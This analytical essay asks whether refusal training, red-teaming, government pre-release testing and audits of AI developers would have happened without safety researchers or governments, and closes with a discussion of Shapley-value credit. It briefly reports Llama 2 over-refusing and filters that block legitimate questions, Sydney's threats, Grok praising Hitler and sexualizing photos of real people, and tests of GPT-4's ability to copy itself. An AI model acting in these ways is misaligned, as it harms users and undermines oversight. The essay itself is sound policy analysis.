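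The absence of other labs is harder to interpret. OpenAI had published the method, so Google's language teams or Meta could have copied it. They hadn't by 2022, which suggests they didn't yet think it was worth the effort. This fits Christiano's claim that it would have been done "later when it mattered". After ChatGPT showed that it mattered, Meta used human feedback to train Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. But Meta could use a method that others had tested, so we can't infer from its speed how long it would have taken to develop one.

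A rough calculation assumes that without the OpenAI group, other companies would have started trying when GPT-3 came out, with a constant hazard of success of 0.5 a year (an invented figure). There would then have been about a 44% chance that nobody had succeeded by January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers. If nobody had, the expected wait would have been another two years, so the group's work would have saved 0.44 × 2 years, or about 11 months, on average. Someone who shares Habryka's view of the other labs would use a lower hazard and get a longer gain.

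### How good were the substitutes?

Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well looks too generous to imitation if it is about the overall quality of answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good answers. Two other versions, trained on public collections of language tasks, won 27% and 30% of the time against the same imitator. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from an imitator ten times its size.

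Christiano's evidence was a comparison of two later OpenAI models. The first had learned to imitate answers that people rated highly, and the second had full human-feedback training, but he had seen only modest differences between them. Others in the discussion pointed out that the models' underlying training data might also have differed, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the technique's effect.

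The substitutes look much better for refusals. Facebook's altered conversations and Google's filter both reduced unsafe replies without reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues got some of the effect from a prompt of about 4,600 words, given to the model before each conversation. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behavior. Bai and colleagues found that a detector for unusual inputs could reject most harmful requests with few or no examples of them.

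Human feedback also doesn't produce refusals unless developers train for them. InstructGPT usually did what users told it to, even if the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the models' greatest limitation and planned to work on refusals later. To train its models to refuse, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke them and mark the more harmful of two replies, then rewarded the models for avoiding such replies. Its models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke. What a model refuses therefore seems to depend more on the examples people choose than on the training method.

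### The disputed evidence from Sydney

Habryka thought Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had settled whether another method could have replaced human feedback. He believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method, and that the result was too erratic to sell. If he was right about the training, Sydney and ChatGPT are almost a natural experiment, because both were built from OpenAI's models and released within three months of each other, but only ChatGPT had human-feedback training.

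Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. The theory that it hadn't used reinforcement learning came from a writer who inferred it from the chatbot's behavior and from public remarks by Microsoft staff, who described supervised training and filters but didn't mention reinforcement learning. Later evidence fit the theory. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4, and according to press reports OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training before release. But a Microsoft manager wrote on 1 March that Bing's new conversation modes used different fine-tuning and human-feedback training, which could mean that Microsoft had just added such training or that it had used it all along.

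Even if the theory is right, the comparison isn't a fair test of imitation. Microsoft was in a hurry to launch before Google, and Sydney read live search results, which soon included articles about its own strange behavior. Another participant in the discussion observed that Sydney kept repeating itself, which neither LaMDA nor OpenAI's earlier imitation-trained model did, and concluded that Microsoft had done the job badly. Habryka was skeptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation and no human feedback, its failures would be much worse than ChatGPT's. The 1 March remark suggests that Microsoft never tried this.

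Sydney's most famous failures were threats and declarations of love in long conversations, which have little to do with refusing harmful requests. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described testing how the chatbot handled requests for help planning an attack on a school. If Microsoft did not use human-feedback training, Sydney is evidence that a company could work on refusals without it, though the company's product might be unstable in other ways.

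Some method of training refusals would almost certainly have existed by the end of 2023, because Facebook had one in 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who worried about dangerous AI probably made a better one available sooner, perhaps by about a year. Brand risk may not explain Facebook's method, though. Xu and colleagues mention Tay as a warning, but they also write about bias and abuse as problems in their own right, and researchers with those concerns would still have been working in the field without the researchers who worried about dangerous AI.

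### Would companies have put refusals in their products?

A company that fears embarrassment can train its chatbot to refuse some requests or keep it away from the public. Before ChatGPT, large companies mostly kept their chatbots away from the public. Microsoft withdrew Tay, Meta withdrew Galactica, and Google presented LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't let the public try it until August 2022, and then only in limited demonstrations. If nothing had changed, brand risk might have led to little refusal training, because companies would have released few chatbots.

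Brand risk led to refusal training only in combination with competition, which became stronger once ChatGPT made it expensive to stay out of the market. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day or so in 2016, but in 2023 it kept Bing's chatbot, Sydney, running while it shortened conversations and continued to adjust the model. A company that is determined to offer a chatbot and also afraid of headlines has little choice except to make it decline some requests.

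If brand risk is the main reason for refusals, they should be stronger in consumer products than in models for developers, who put their own names on what they build. The early record partly fits:

| Model | Who could use it | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | Developers and businesses | Usually complied |
| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | Researchers and crowdworkers | Trained to refuse |
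| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The public | Trained to refuse |
| Llama 2 Chat, July 2023 | Anyone who downloaded it | Trained to refuse |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, September 2023 | Anyone who downloaded it | Few refusals unless the developer added a safety prompt |

OpenAI's two models fit the prediction best. They came out ten months apart and used the same basic technique, but only the one for the public refused requests. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had written in March 2022, before it had a consumer chatbot to protect, that it planned to work on refusals.

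Mistral, then about five months old, fits too. It announced that its first chat model had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work with users to add one. It also published a short safety prompt and reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test set when given this prompt. So Mistral knew how to make the model refuse and left the choice to whoever built a product with it. When Mistral launched its own consumer chatbot, Le Chat, in February 2024, it included a moderation system that warned users about sensitive content. In 2023, Mistral had less reputation to lose than Microsoft or Google, and it was selling to developers who disliked refusals.

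Llama 2 Chat is a partial exception, since people downloaded it much as they did Mistral's model, yet it refused so readily that users complained. But Meta is a well-known consumer company and had withdrawn Galactica eight months earlier, so a developer's reputation may matter more than how it distributes a model. Meta also released a version of Llama 2 without chat training, which had no trained refusals. We would expect this if brand risk drove refusal training, because few ordinary people would ever use a raw model.

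Anthropic's assistant is harder to explain by brand risk. In April 2022 the company had no product on sale and few people outside the field had heard of it, so an offensive reply could have done little damage to its brand, yet it still trained its models to refuse. Bai and colleagues remarked that aligned models would be more deployable, which shows that they had products in mind, but their stated reasons were mostly about safety.

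Brand risk and competition alone would probably have made every large Western company's consumer chatbot refuse some requests by the end of 2023. They would have been much less likely to lead companies to build refusals into models for developers. ChatGPT also helped start that competition, so if OpenAI's safety researchers helped make it presentable enough to launch, the rush of products that made refusals necessary might have come later without them.

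### What would the models have refused?

If brand risk alone had produced refusal training, refusals should depend more on how embarrassing an answer would be than on how much harm it could do. A rude reply is easy to photograph and share, while a helpful answer to someone with a dangerous plan may never become public. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a chatbot helps someone cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, and that the company is worth $100 billion (all the numbers are invented). The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. Shareholders would therefore lose money on a safeguard that prevented the disaster for $30 million a year, even though it would save the public far more than that.

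Xu and colleagues chose to have their chatbot avoid politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and sex and dating. These look like topics that embarrass companies, though bad medical advice can also do serious harm. The absence of weapons is weak evidence of the researchers' priorities, because they picked topics partly for the available training data and their chatbot was too weak to be much help with a weapon. Still, Anthropic's first examples, a year or so later, were very different and included building a bomb and planning a bank robbery. Bai and colleagues mostly let Anthropic's crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant instead of giving them a detailed list, so crowdworkers, rather than executives or safety researchers, made some of the early choices about what to refuse.

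xAI's chatbot Grok is a useful test because the company advertised it as less restricted than its rivals. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions, and promised to publish them and to monitor Grok around the clock. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims, and apologized. Publicity seems to have been enough to prompt both fixes within days, although a Turkish court also restricted access to some of Grok's posts in July.

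The next scandal went differently. From late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Bad publicity began almost immediately, but xAI's first real restriction came on 9 January 2026, after officials in India, Britain and the EU had demanded action. It only limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

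xAI quickly changed what Grok said about Hitler after public embarrassment, but it changed what Grok did to people in photographs only under pressure from governments. The harm from the photographs was arguably worse because it had identifiable victims, but the feature was also popular with some users. Brand risk can even discourage refusals if a company promotes its model as one that rarely refuses. It also isn't clear that the Hitler posts hurt xAI much. Less than a week after them, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

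Brand risk explains the safeguards against biological misuse that companies introduced in 2025 least well. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters for a narrow set of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with an agent it had added to ChatGPT. No public scandal about a chatbot and a biological weapon had forced either company to act. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. They also do little for a company's everyday image, because most users never notice them.

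Two arguments could still support the brand-risk explanation. First, a biological attack traced to a chatbot would be the worst publicity imaginable, so a cautious company would pay to avoid even a small chance of it. This is true, but it was equally true of companies that spent much less on the problem, and because a company can lose only so much, its incentive is weaker than the danger warrants. Second, both companies had promised stronger protections in their frontier safety policies, and breaking those promises would have been embarrassing. This seems to be part of the explanation, but people worried about catastrophic risks had pushed for those promises in the first place, so in this case brand risk helped enforce commitments that it hadn't brought about.

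xAI provides a further hint. In August 2025, a month after the Hitler posts, it described filters on Grok for requests about biological and chemical weapons. If a company that advertised its lack of restrictions still blocked these requests, perhaps any large developer would have done so eventually. But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and could see what Anthropic and OpenAI were doing, so it isn't an example of a company acting on brand risk alone.

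Without the researchers who worried about dangerous AI, chatbots would probably still refuse to write racist abuse or sexual content about children, or to help with a bombing when asked plainly. Their protection against biological misuse would probably have been weaker in 2025, or would have come only after a frightening incident or a law.

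## Would red-teaming and pre-release testing have happened without governments?

Anthropic's 2025 filters against biological misuse followed from its test results, which a developer that never tests its models wouldn't have. Governments have a better claim to credit for testing than for refusals, because they repeatedly asked companies to test from 2023 onward. But "testing" covers four practices, and governments may have been necessary for only some of them.

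| Practice | Who does the work | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The company's staff and contractors | The model |
| Outside expert testing | Specialists whom the company invites | The model, usually on the company's terms |
| Government access | A public body, such as the UK institute or CAISI | The model, sometimes using classified knowledge |
| Independent audit | A third party with access to confidential information | The company's claims, records and decisions, as well as its models |

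### Before governments asked

Microsoft was already stress-testing its chatbot Tay in 2016, though it missed the weakness that ruined the bot. In February 2022, DeepMind published a way to automate the work. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive answers. That August, Anthropic released nearly 39,000 attacks by crowdworkers on its models for other researchers to study.

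Outside testing also came early. OpenAI invited specialists to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and more than fifty to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. Even this well-known test was limited, because the group worked with early versions of the model and couldn't train them further.

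No law required any of this, and fear of a coming law poorly explains what companies did in 2022. The EU had proposed its AI Act by then, but according to CSIS, the EU had to rush to cover generative models in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

The early record covers only a few developers, and by the summer of 2023 it becomes harder to interpret. Meta released Llama 2 three days before the White House announced its commitments, and reported that more than 350 people, some from outside the company, had red-teamed the model. Meta therefore did this testing before it signed, but the White House had been talking to the heads of leading labs since May, so Meta may already have known what it would promise.

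### What the promises and the order added

President Biden followed the July 2023 commitments with an executive order on 30 October. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the order as building on the commitments.

| Practice | Before July 2023 | July 2023 commitments | October 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Several leading developers | All seven companies promise it | Developers of the largest models must report their results |
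| Outside expert testing | OpenAI, for its main releases | All seven promise it | No duty on companies |
| Government access | None that companies had announced | A promise to share information about risks | No duty to hand over a model |
| Independent audit | None in the full sense | Not included | Not included |

In the commitments, all seven companies said they would do testing that some of them already did, and they named biology and cybersecurity as priorities. But Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies didn't say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies also didn't say whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change. A company could therefore keep its promise with much the same testing that OpenAI had arranged for GPT-4.

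The order added a legal duty for developers of very large models to tell the government the results of their red-team tests. It didn't require them to run any particular test or to wait for approval before release. The duty began at 10²⁶ training operations, and Epoch AI's list, as CSIS reports it, had only three models above that level in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Companies released all three after President Trump had repealed the order. The duty also applied to models in training, so it may have covered some of these models in 2024, but it can't have been the main reason companies tested the models that people were using at the time.

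The executive order on AI probably had more effect through government than through companies. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying primarily to the government. The order directed agencies to work on testing guidance, and the US AI Safety Institute grew out of the same effort.

### Letting governments in

Governments trivially pass the but-for test for government access to models, since nobody can give a model to an institute that doesn't exist. A more useful question is what led companies to cooperate once the institutes existed.

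Companies agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to have their models tested before release, but that promise wasn't enough to secure access from all of them. By February 2024, the UK institute had announced that it was testing models before release. But in April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers still hadn't given it that access. Both accounts can be true if one company had cooperated and the others hadn't. In June, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and in August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes then published joint tests of an Anthropic model in November and an OpenAI model in December.

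No law forced either company to do this. By then, the institutes had hired people whose findings a developer might want. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US institute's successor, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Governments can also use knowledge that private testers can't lawfully have, such as classified information about nuclear weapons. If the institutes had never existed, companies could have bought more testing from private groups, but not testing that depends on such knowledge.

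The agreements spread under an administration that opposed AI regulation. By mid-2026 CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the original two companies. CSIS links the government's renewed interest to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself and was released only to selected users in April. Officials considered requiring a review before release, but the order Trump signed on 2 June only invited companies to take part. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order also cut the early access period to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts.

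This cooperation is legally voluntary, but companies now have more to fear from refusing. Ten days after the order, the government used an export-control directive to stop anyone but US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic had released Fable to the public only days earlier, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A developer that has seen this may share its next model with the government early to avoid restrictions after release. So the 2024 agreements are better evidence than those made after June 2026 of what companies will do when a government merely asks.

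### The withdrawal test

Governments sometimes stop asking for red-teaming or pre-release testing, which allows the same kind of counterfactual test as a staff member's departure. If a practice continues after the pressure for it ends, that pressure wasn't needed to sustain it, though it may have been needed to start it.

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal ended the duty to report test results, and no federal rule replaced that duty for the next 17 months. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) treats the June 2026 framework as a voluntary version of the old requirement. However, Biden's order required developers to report test results, while the framework lets them offer the government the model itself.

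Companies didn't need the order to keep testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found in December that more companies had run internal and external evaluations of severe risks than in its previous edition. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that even xAI said it had commissioned outside tests.

How much this should change anyone's mind depends on whether outsiders would have noticed a cutback. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the order was what kept a certain company testing. If it was, there is a 60% chance that the company would have visibly cut back by now. If it wasn't, there is a 10% chance that the company would have cut back for another reason. (All the figures are invented.) Since the company is still testing, the chance that it was relying on the order falls to

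(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%

If cutbacks were a third as likely to be visible, it would fall only to 45%. Outsiders can easily see whether a company publishes test results, but not how hard its testers tried.

There are signs that some tests became more hurried. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, when it had once given them months. But the Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May, when the order was still in force, so competition explains both episodes better than the repeal does. Outside testing was also less independent than it sounds. Google DeepMind let its outside testers choose their own methods, but its own staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports.

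The repeal also removed only one of the pressures on companies to test. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were still due that August, and its Code of Practice would call for outside evaluation unless a model was similar to one already considered safe or the developer couldn't find suitable evaluators. Legislators in New York and California passed their own bills during 2025. Companies could also expect a later president or Congress to bring federal rules back, in which case they would have to rebuild any team they had disbanded. They had already hired red-teamers and built testing into their release schedules, and such practices tend to continue after the original reasons for them are gone. The withdrawal test can therefore rule out the claim that Biden's order sustained testing, but it reveals little about the effect of government pressure as a whole, because other government pressure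 continued after the repeal.

The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Yet they kept testing through the same change in political climate. A company that pauses could lose its place in the market, while a test is fairly cheap and often finds faults that the company would want to fix anyway. The contrast is limited evidence that companies have their own reasons to test, but much weaker reasons to act on a bad result. However, OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, when no federal law required it to.

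### Who had audits before 2026?

Whether audits would have happened without governments is harder to judge because there is so little history to compare with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. By that definition, an expert who spends a week trying to get a chatbot to explain nerve agents isn't conducting an audit. An auditor would also want to know who saw the results and whether anyone could have stopped the release.

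Nobody seems to have counted how many companies had such audits, and the answer depends on the definition. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies, but also that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They call the lowest "the peak of current practices" and say the top two aren't yet feasible. They add that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. The closest precedent at a leading developer is probably METR's 2025 review of a single Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, for which METR saw unpublished material. By the full definition, probably no frontier developer had been audited by the start of 2026.

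Several groups were pushing for audits by then. In January, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit to promote them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In July, Illinois passed its law requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028. The same month, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry body to test advanced models, based on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea by mid-September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to its own risk teams' and the right to publish.

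The White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight came after all of this, on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the accord and circulated the first draft before the White House lunch, according to press reports that Stan (2026) summarizes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, although officials helped shape it. The accord had no penalties and no timetable. The dates were set at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, where the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline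 for external auditor*. The companies are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing anything, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### What the accord could have changed

The accord can't have introduced the idea of audits, and for developers covered by the Illinois law, it can't bring them forward by much more than a year or two. Its effect probably varies a lot by company. Anthropic had already committed to third-party audits by the summer, so the accord may have given it little more than a deadline. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange independent checks. It also found no evidence that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had a meaningful safety team, so hiring an auditor would be a real change for xAI. The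 accord could matter for longer if Congress overrides the Illinois law, as the White House wants it to do with many state AI laws.

The government may have contributed most by bringing rivals together. The only company to open its records to an auditor takes on costs and embarrassment that its competitors avoid, so each may prefer to wait. A joint promise makes waiting less attractive. Perhaps the companies would have made one through the industry body they were already discussing, but after two months of talks they had not announced such a body.

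Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison, because their leaders attended the lunch but neither company signed. If both have hired auditors by the end of 2027, the accord probably made little difference to whether large companies hired them. If neither has, the accord looks more important. However, the two companies may have refused because they already disliked the idea. They may also copy the signatories later, which would hide some of the accord's effect. Researchers using this comparison should record what all eight companies have in place now, before the first contracts start.

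They should also record what the contracts allow. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* cites an October Reuters report that the two companies had sought control over what independent evaluators could publish. The companies said they were protecting confidential information. That is a reasonable concern, but outsiders can't easily tell a trade secret from an awkward finding. Chiodo also worries that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will befriend them. If an accord produced six auditors with no power to publish, it would have done little to bring forward a working safeguard.

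### Testing to keep the law away

So far, the early tests of 2022 have counted as evidence that companies didn't need governments to make them test. But companies may test because they hope to avoid stricter laws, in which case governments were necessary even when they passed none.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a version of this argument. They see evaluations as a way for companies to steer governments toward voluntary standards, in which the companies remain the technical authorities. One of their examples is Amodei's 2024 response to a California bill, in which he said the science of evaluation was too new for lawmakers to be very prescriptive. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 to concentrate on helping that science mature. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and a company can use a good test to argue against a law.

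The argument explains fairly well why California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills amid industry opposition, while leading developers kept inviting outside testers. Those companies apparently valued being free to choose the tester, the timing and the terms. The laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The argument doesn't explain DeepMind's and Anthropic's work in 2022, when few legislators were thinking about language models.

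The accord fits this explanation best. An industry leader drafted it while Congress was considering regulation and after Illinois had made audits compulsory, and it offers a milder version of what legislators might otherwise impose. But the accord also states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws", which suggests that preventing a law was not its only purpose. Some signatories may want a law so that every competitor faces the same duty.

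If companies are hiring auditors mainly to hold off legislation, they should lose interest once legislation is no longer a threat. Congress could create a test of this by overriding state audit rules without adding its own. No American law would then require audits when the auditors' contracts came up for renewal, and companies that renewed on equally demanding terms would show that they had another reason to be audited.

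## How should credit be divided when several actors were needed?

Suppose an outside evaluation of a new AI model needs researchers who know how to run it, a developer willing to give them access, and a foundation to pay for it. If any one of them were missing, the evaluation wouldn't happen. Each therefore passes the but-for test and can truthfully claim the whole evaluation as its effect, so anyone who adds up their claims will count three evaluations when there was only one.

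These claims are all true, but a funder rewarding past work from a fixed budget needs shares of credit that add up to the whole outcome, and the but-for test doesn't provide them.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing credit comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. Imagine the actors arriving one at a time, and credit each with the difference its arrival makes. This depends on the order in which they arrive, so the rule takes the average over every possible order:

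Shapley value of actor i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

Here n is the number of actors, n! is the number of orders in which they can arrive, and v is what a group would achieve without the others. For a single safeguard, v is 1 if the group could produce it and 0 if not. In the outside test example, whoever arrives last makes the test possible. Each actor is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

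Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two actors get equal shares if they would add the same amount to any group. An actor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If we divide the credit for two safeguards separately, each actor's two shares add up to the share it would get if we divided the credit for both at once.

The last condition lets us divide credit one safeguard at a time. Suppose, as before, that three of the seven frameworks that followed the Seoul summit needed the governments' request for a promise, and that either the request or the prospect of legislation was enough for the other four. The request gets all the credit for the three and half the credit for the four, which adds up to five frameworks. The prospect of legislation gets the other half, or two frameworks. The but-for test would credit the request with three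 frameworks and the prospect of legislation with none.

### A worked example

Suppose a new safeguard requires a technique that only one group of researchers can supply. A company will adopt the safeguard if either the government or the public presses for it, but not otherwise. The researchers supply the technique, the government and the public both press for the safeguard, and the company adopts it.

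| Order of arrival | Who completes the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Researchers, government, public | Government |
| Researchers, public, government | Public |
| Government, researchers, public | Researchers |
| Public, researchers, government | Researchers |
| Government, public, researchers | Researchers |
| Public, government, researchers | Researchers |

The researchers complete the safeguard in four of the six orders, so they get 2/3 of the credit. The government and the public get 1/6 each. The but-for test gives the researchers 1 and the others 0, even though the company would have done nothing without pressure from the government or the public.

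The Shapley value averages each actor's contribution over every possible order of acting, so actually having gone first earns no extra credit. Suppose the outcome is that the industry had a frontier safety policy by the end of 2023, and that OpenAI would have published its policy regardless of Anthropic. Each company then gets half the credit. Anthropic gets more credit for being earlier if the outcome is instead the number of months the industry had a policy. By the end of 2024, that would have been about 15 months with Anthropic's policy alone, about 12 with OpenAI's alone, and 15 with both. The Shapley values are then 9 months for Anthropic and 6 for OpenAI, compared with 3 and 0 under the but-for test.

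### The case against counterfactuals

*Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) argues that people trying to do good should use the Shapley value instead of asking what difference they made by themselves. One reason is that counterfactual credit can add up to too little as well as too much. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus around the same time, so by the but-for test neither made a difference and neither gets any credit, whereas the Shapley value gives them half each.

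The same thing happens with blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 and release it to the public, when a single release would have done all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. If the damage is 10 million units, the Shapley value assigns 1 million to each person.

His other main argument is about incentives. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a project worth 15 units, which needs both donations, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both give to the joint project, each can claim 15 units, which looks better than 10. But the total is then 15 units, when the separate projects would have produced 20. Under the Shapley value, each would get only 7.5 from the joint project, so both would choose the separate ones.

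Sempere also gives an informal proof that donors who each seek the highest Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. In it, he treats every dollar as an actor and funds the projects with the highest value per dollar first. The conclusion seems too optimistic, because the donors must all follow the rule and, when a project needs several of them, must also agree to fund it. If the joint project were worth 30 units, Alice's share would be 15, but she would achieve nothing by giving to it while Bob funded something else.

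The first AI safety group to report its Shapley value would also look worse, for no good reason, than rivals that reported what would have been lost without them. If a $5,000 donation saves a life only with the help of three other necessary actors, its cost per life is $5,000 by the but-for test and $20,000 by the Shapley value.

### Who is on the list?

Shapley values depend on how we divide the world into actors. If we replace "the government" in the worked example with a legislature and an agency, we have to say whether either could have pressed the company successfully by itself.

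| | One government | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2/3 | 3/4 | 7/12 |
| Legislature | – | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Agency | – | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Government in total | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Public | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

If either part of the government can apply enough pressure alone, the company faces three substitutable sources of pressure. The researchers then complete the safeguard in every imaginary order except those where they arrive first, so they get 3/4 of the credit. If the government needs both parts, its pressure takes longer to assemble, and the public completes the safeguard more often. Splitting the government in two happens to leave its total share unchanged in both versions, but the public's share halves in the first and rises by half in the second, even though the public's actions are the same.

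A split can also change the share of the actor that splits. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues studied this as a form of cheating in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014). If three voters are all necessary, each has 1/3 of the power. If one of them splits into two voters who are both necessary, each of the four voters has 1/4, so the two halves together have 1/2. Under other voting rules, the same split leaves their combined share at 1/3 or cuts it to 1/6. Splitting in two can at most double an actor's share, but when there are many voters it can reduce the share by much more than half.

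Counting actors who were there all along changes the shares just as much. The division of credit for the seven Seoul frameworks left out the companies that wrote them. If each company counts as a necessary actor, the request's credit falls from 5 frameworks to about 2.2, the prospect of legislation gets about 0.7, and the companies get about 4.2. A British official and a company executive could therefore agree on every fact about Seoul and still report very different shares because they counted different actors.

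Credit can even go to people who did none of the work. In another of Sempere's examples, several qualified people apply for one job. With three applicants and a job worth 100 units, the employer gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two the employer turns down. These shares may fairly measure how replaceable each of them was, but they would be an odd basis for rewarding people.

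One reply is to choose the list of actors before calculating anything, based on what the answer is for. If a prize will go to organizations, the organizations are the actors, and nobody can gain by listing departments separately. Another reply is that a comparison may hold even when the shares change. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 to get vaccinated. With one government, the charity's cost per vaccination is 40 cents and the government's is about $18. If we split the government into ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's cost rises to $2.20 and each agency's is about $17. The charity is still much cheaper, though its advantage falls from about 46 times to about 8. An analyst who tries several reasonable lists can at least see which conclusions don't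 depend on the choice.

### Guessing what other groups would have done

In the worked example, three actors can form eight groups, counting the empty one. We know the historical result for only one group, the one in which all three acted. We can infer five other results by logic, because any group without the researchers has no technique and the researchers alone have no pressure behind them. The remaining two values are guesses about whether the researchers would have succeeded with only the government or only the public.

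Suppose we are sure about the government but think public pressure had only a probability p of being enough by itself. The shares become

researchers = (3 + p) / 6

government = (3 − 2p) / 6

public = p / 6

Under the Shapley value, the government's share is 1/2 if public pressure would certainly have failed and 1/6 if it would certainly have succeeded. The but-for test gives an even wider range, from 1 to 0, because it measures the government's effect as 1 − p, where p is the probability that public pressure would have succeeded. With three actors, calculating the Shapley value also requires no more guesses than applying the but-for test to each actor in turn.

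The objection is much stronger with many actors. The but-for test needs one guess per actor, while the Shapley value needs an outcome for every possible group of actors. Sixteen companies can form 65,536 groups. Software can work through a sample of these groups, but someone still has to supply the outcome for each one.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that for some of the most important causes nobody can supply the numbers that Shapley values require. They consider campaigns against harmful customs, such as footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. To calculate anyone's Shapley value, we would need to know how large that minority had to be. Campaigners in China couldn't have estimated this from earlier successes elsewhere, because no other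 country practiced footbinding. Côté and Steuwer also doubt that one custom is a reliable guide to another, since people can disagree about whether the two are similar enough.

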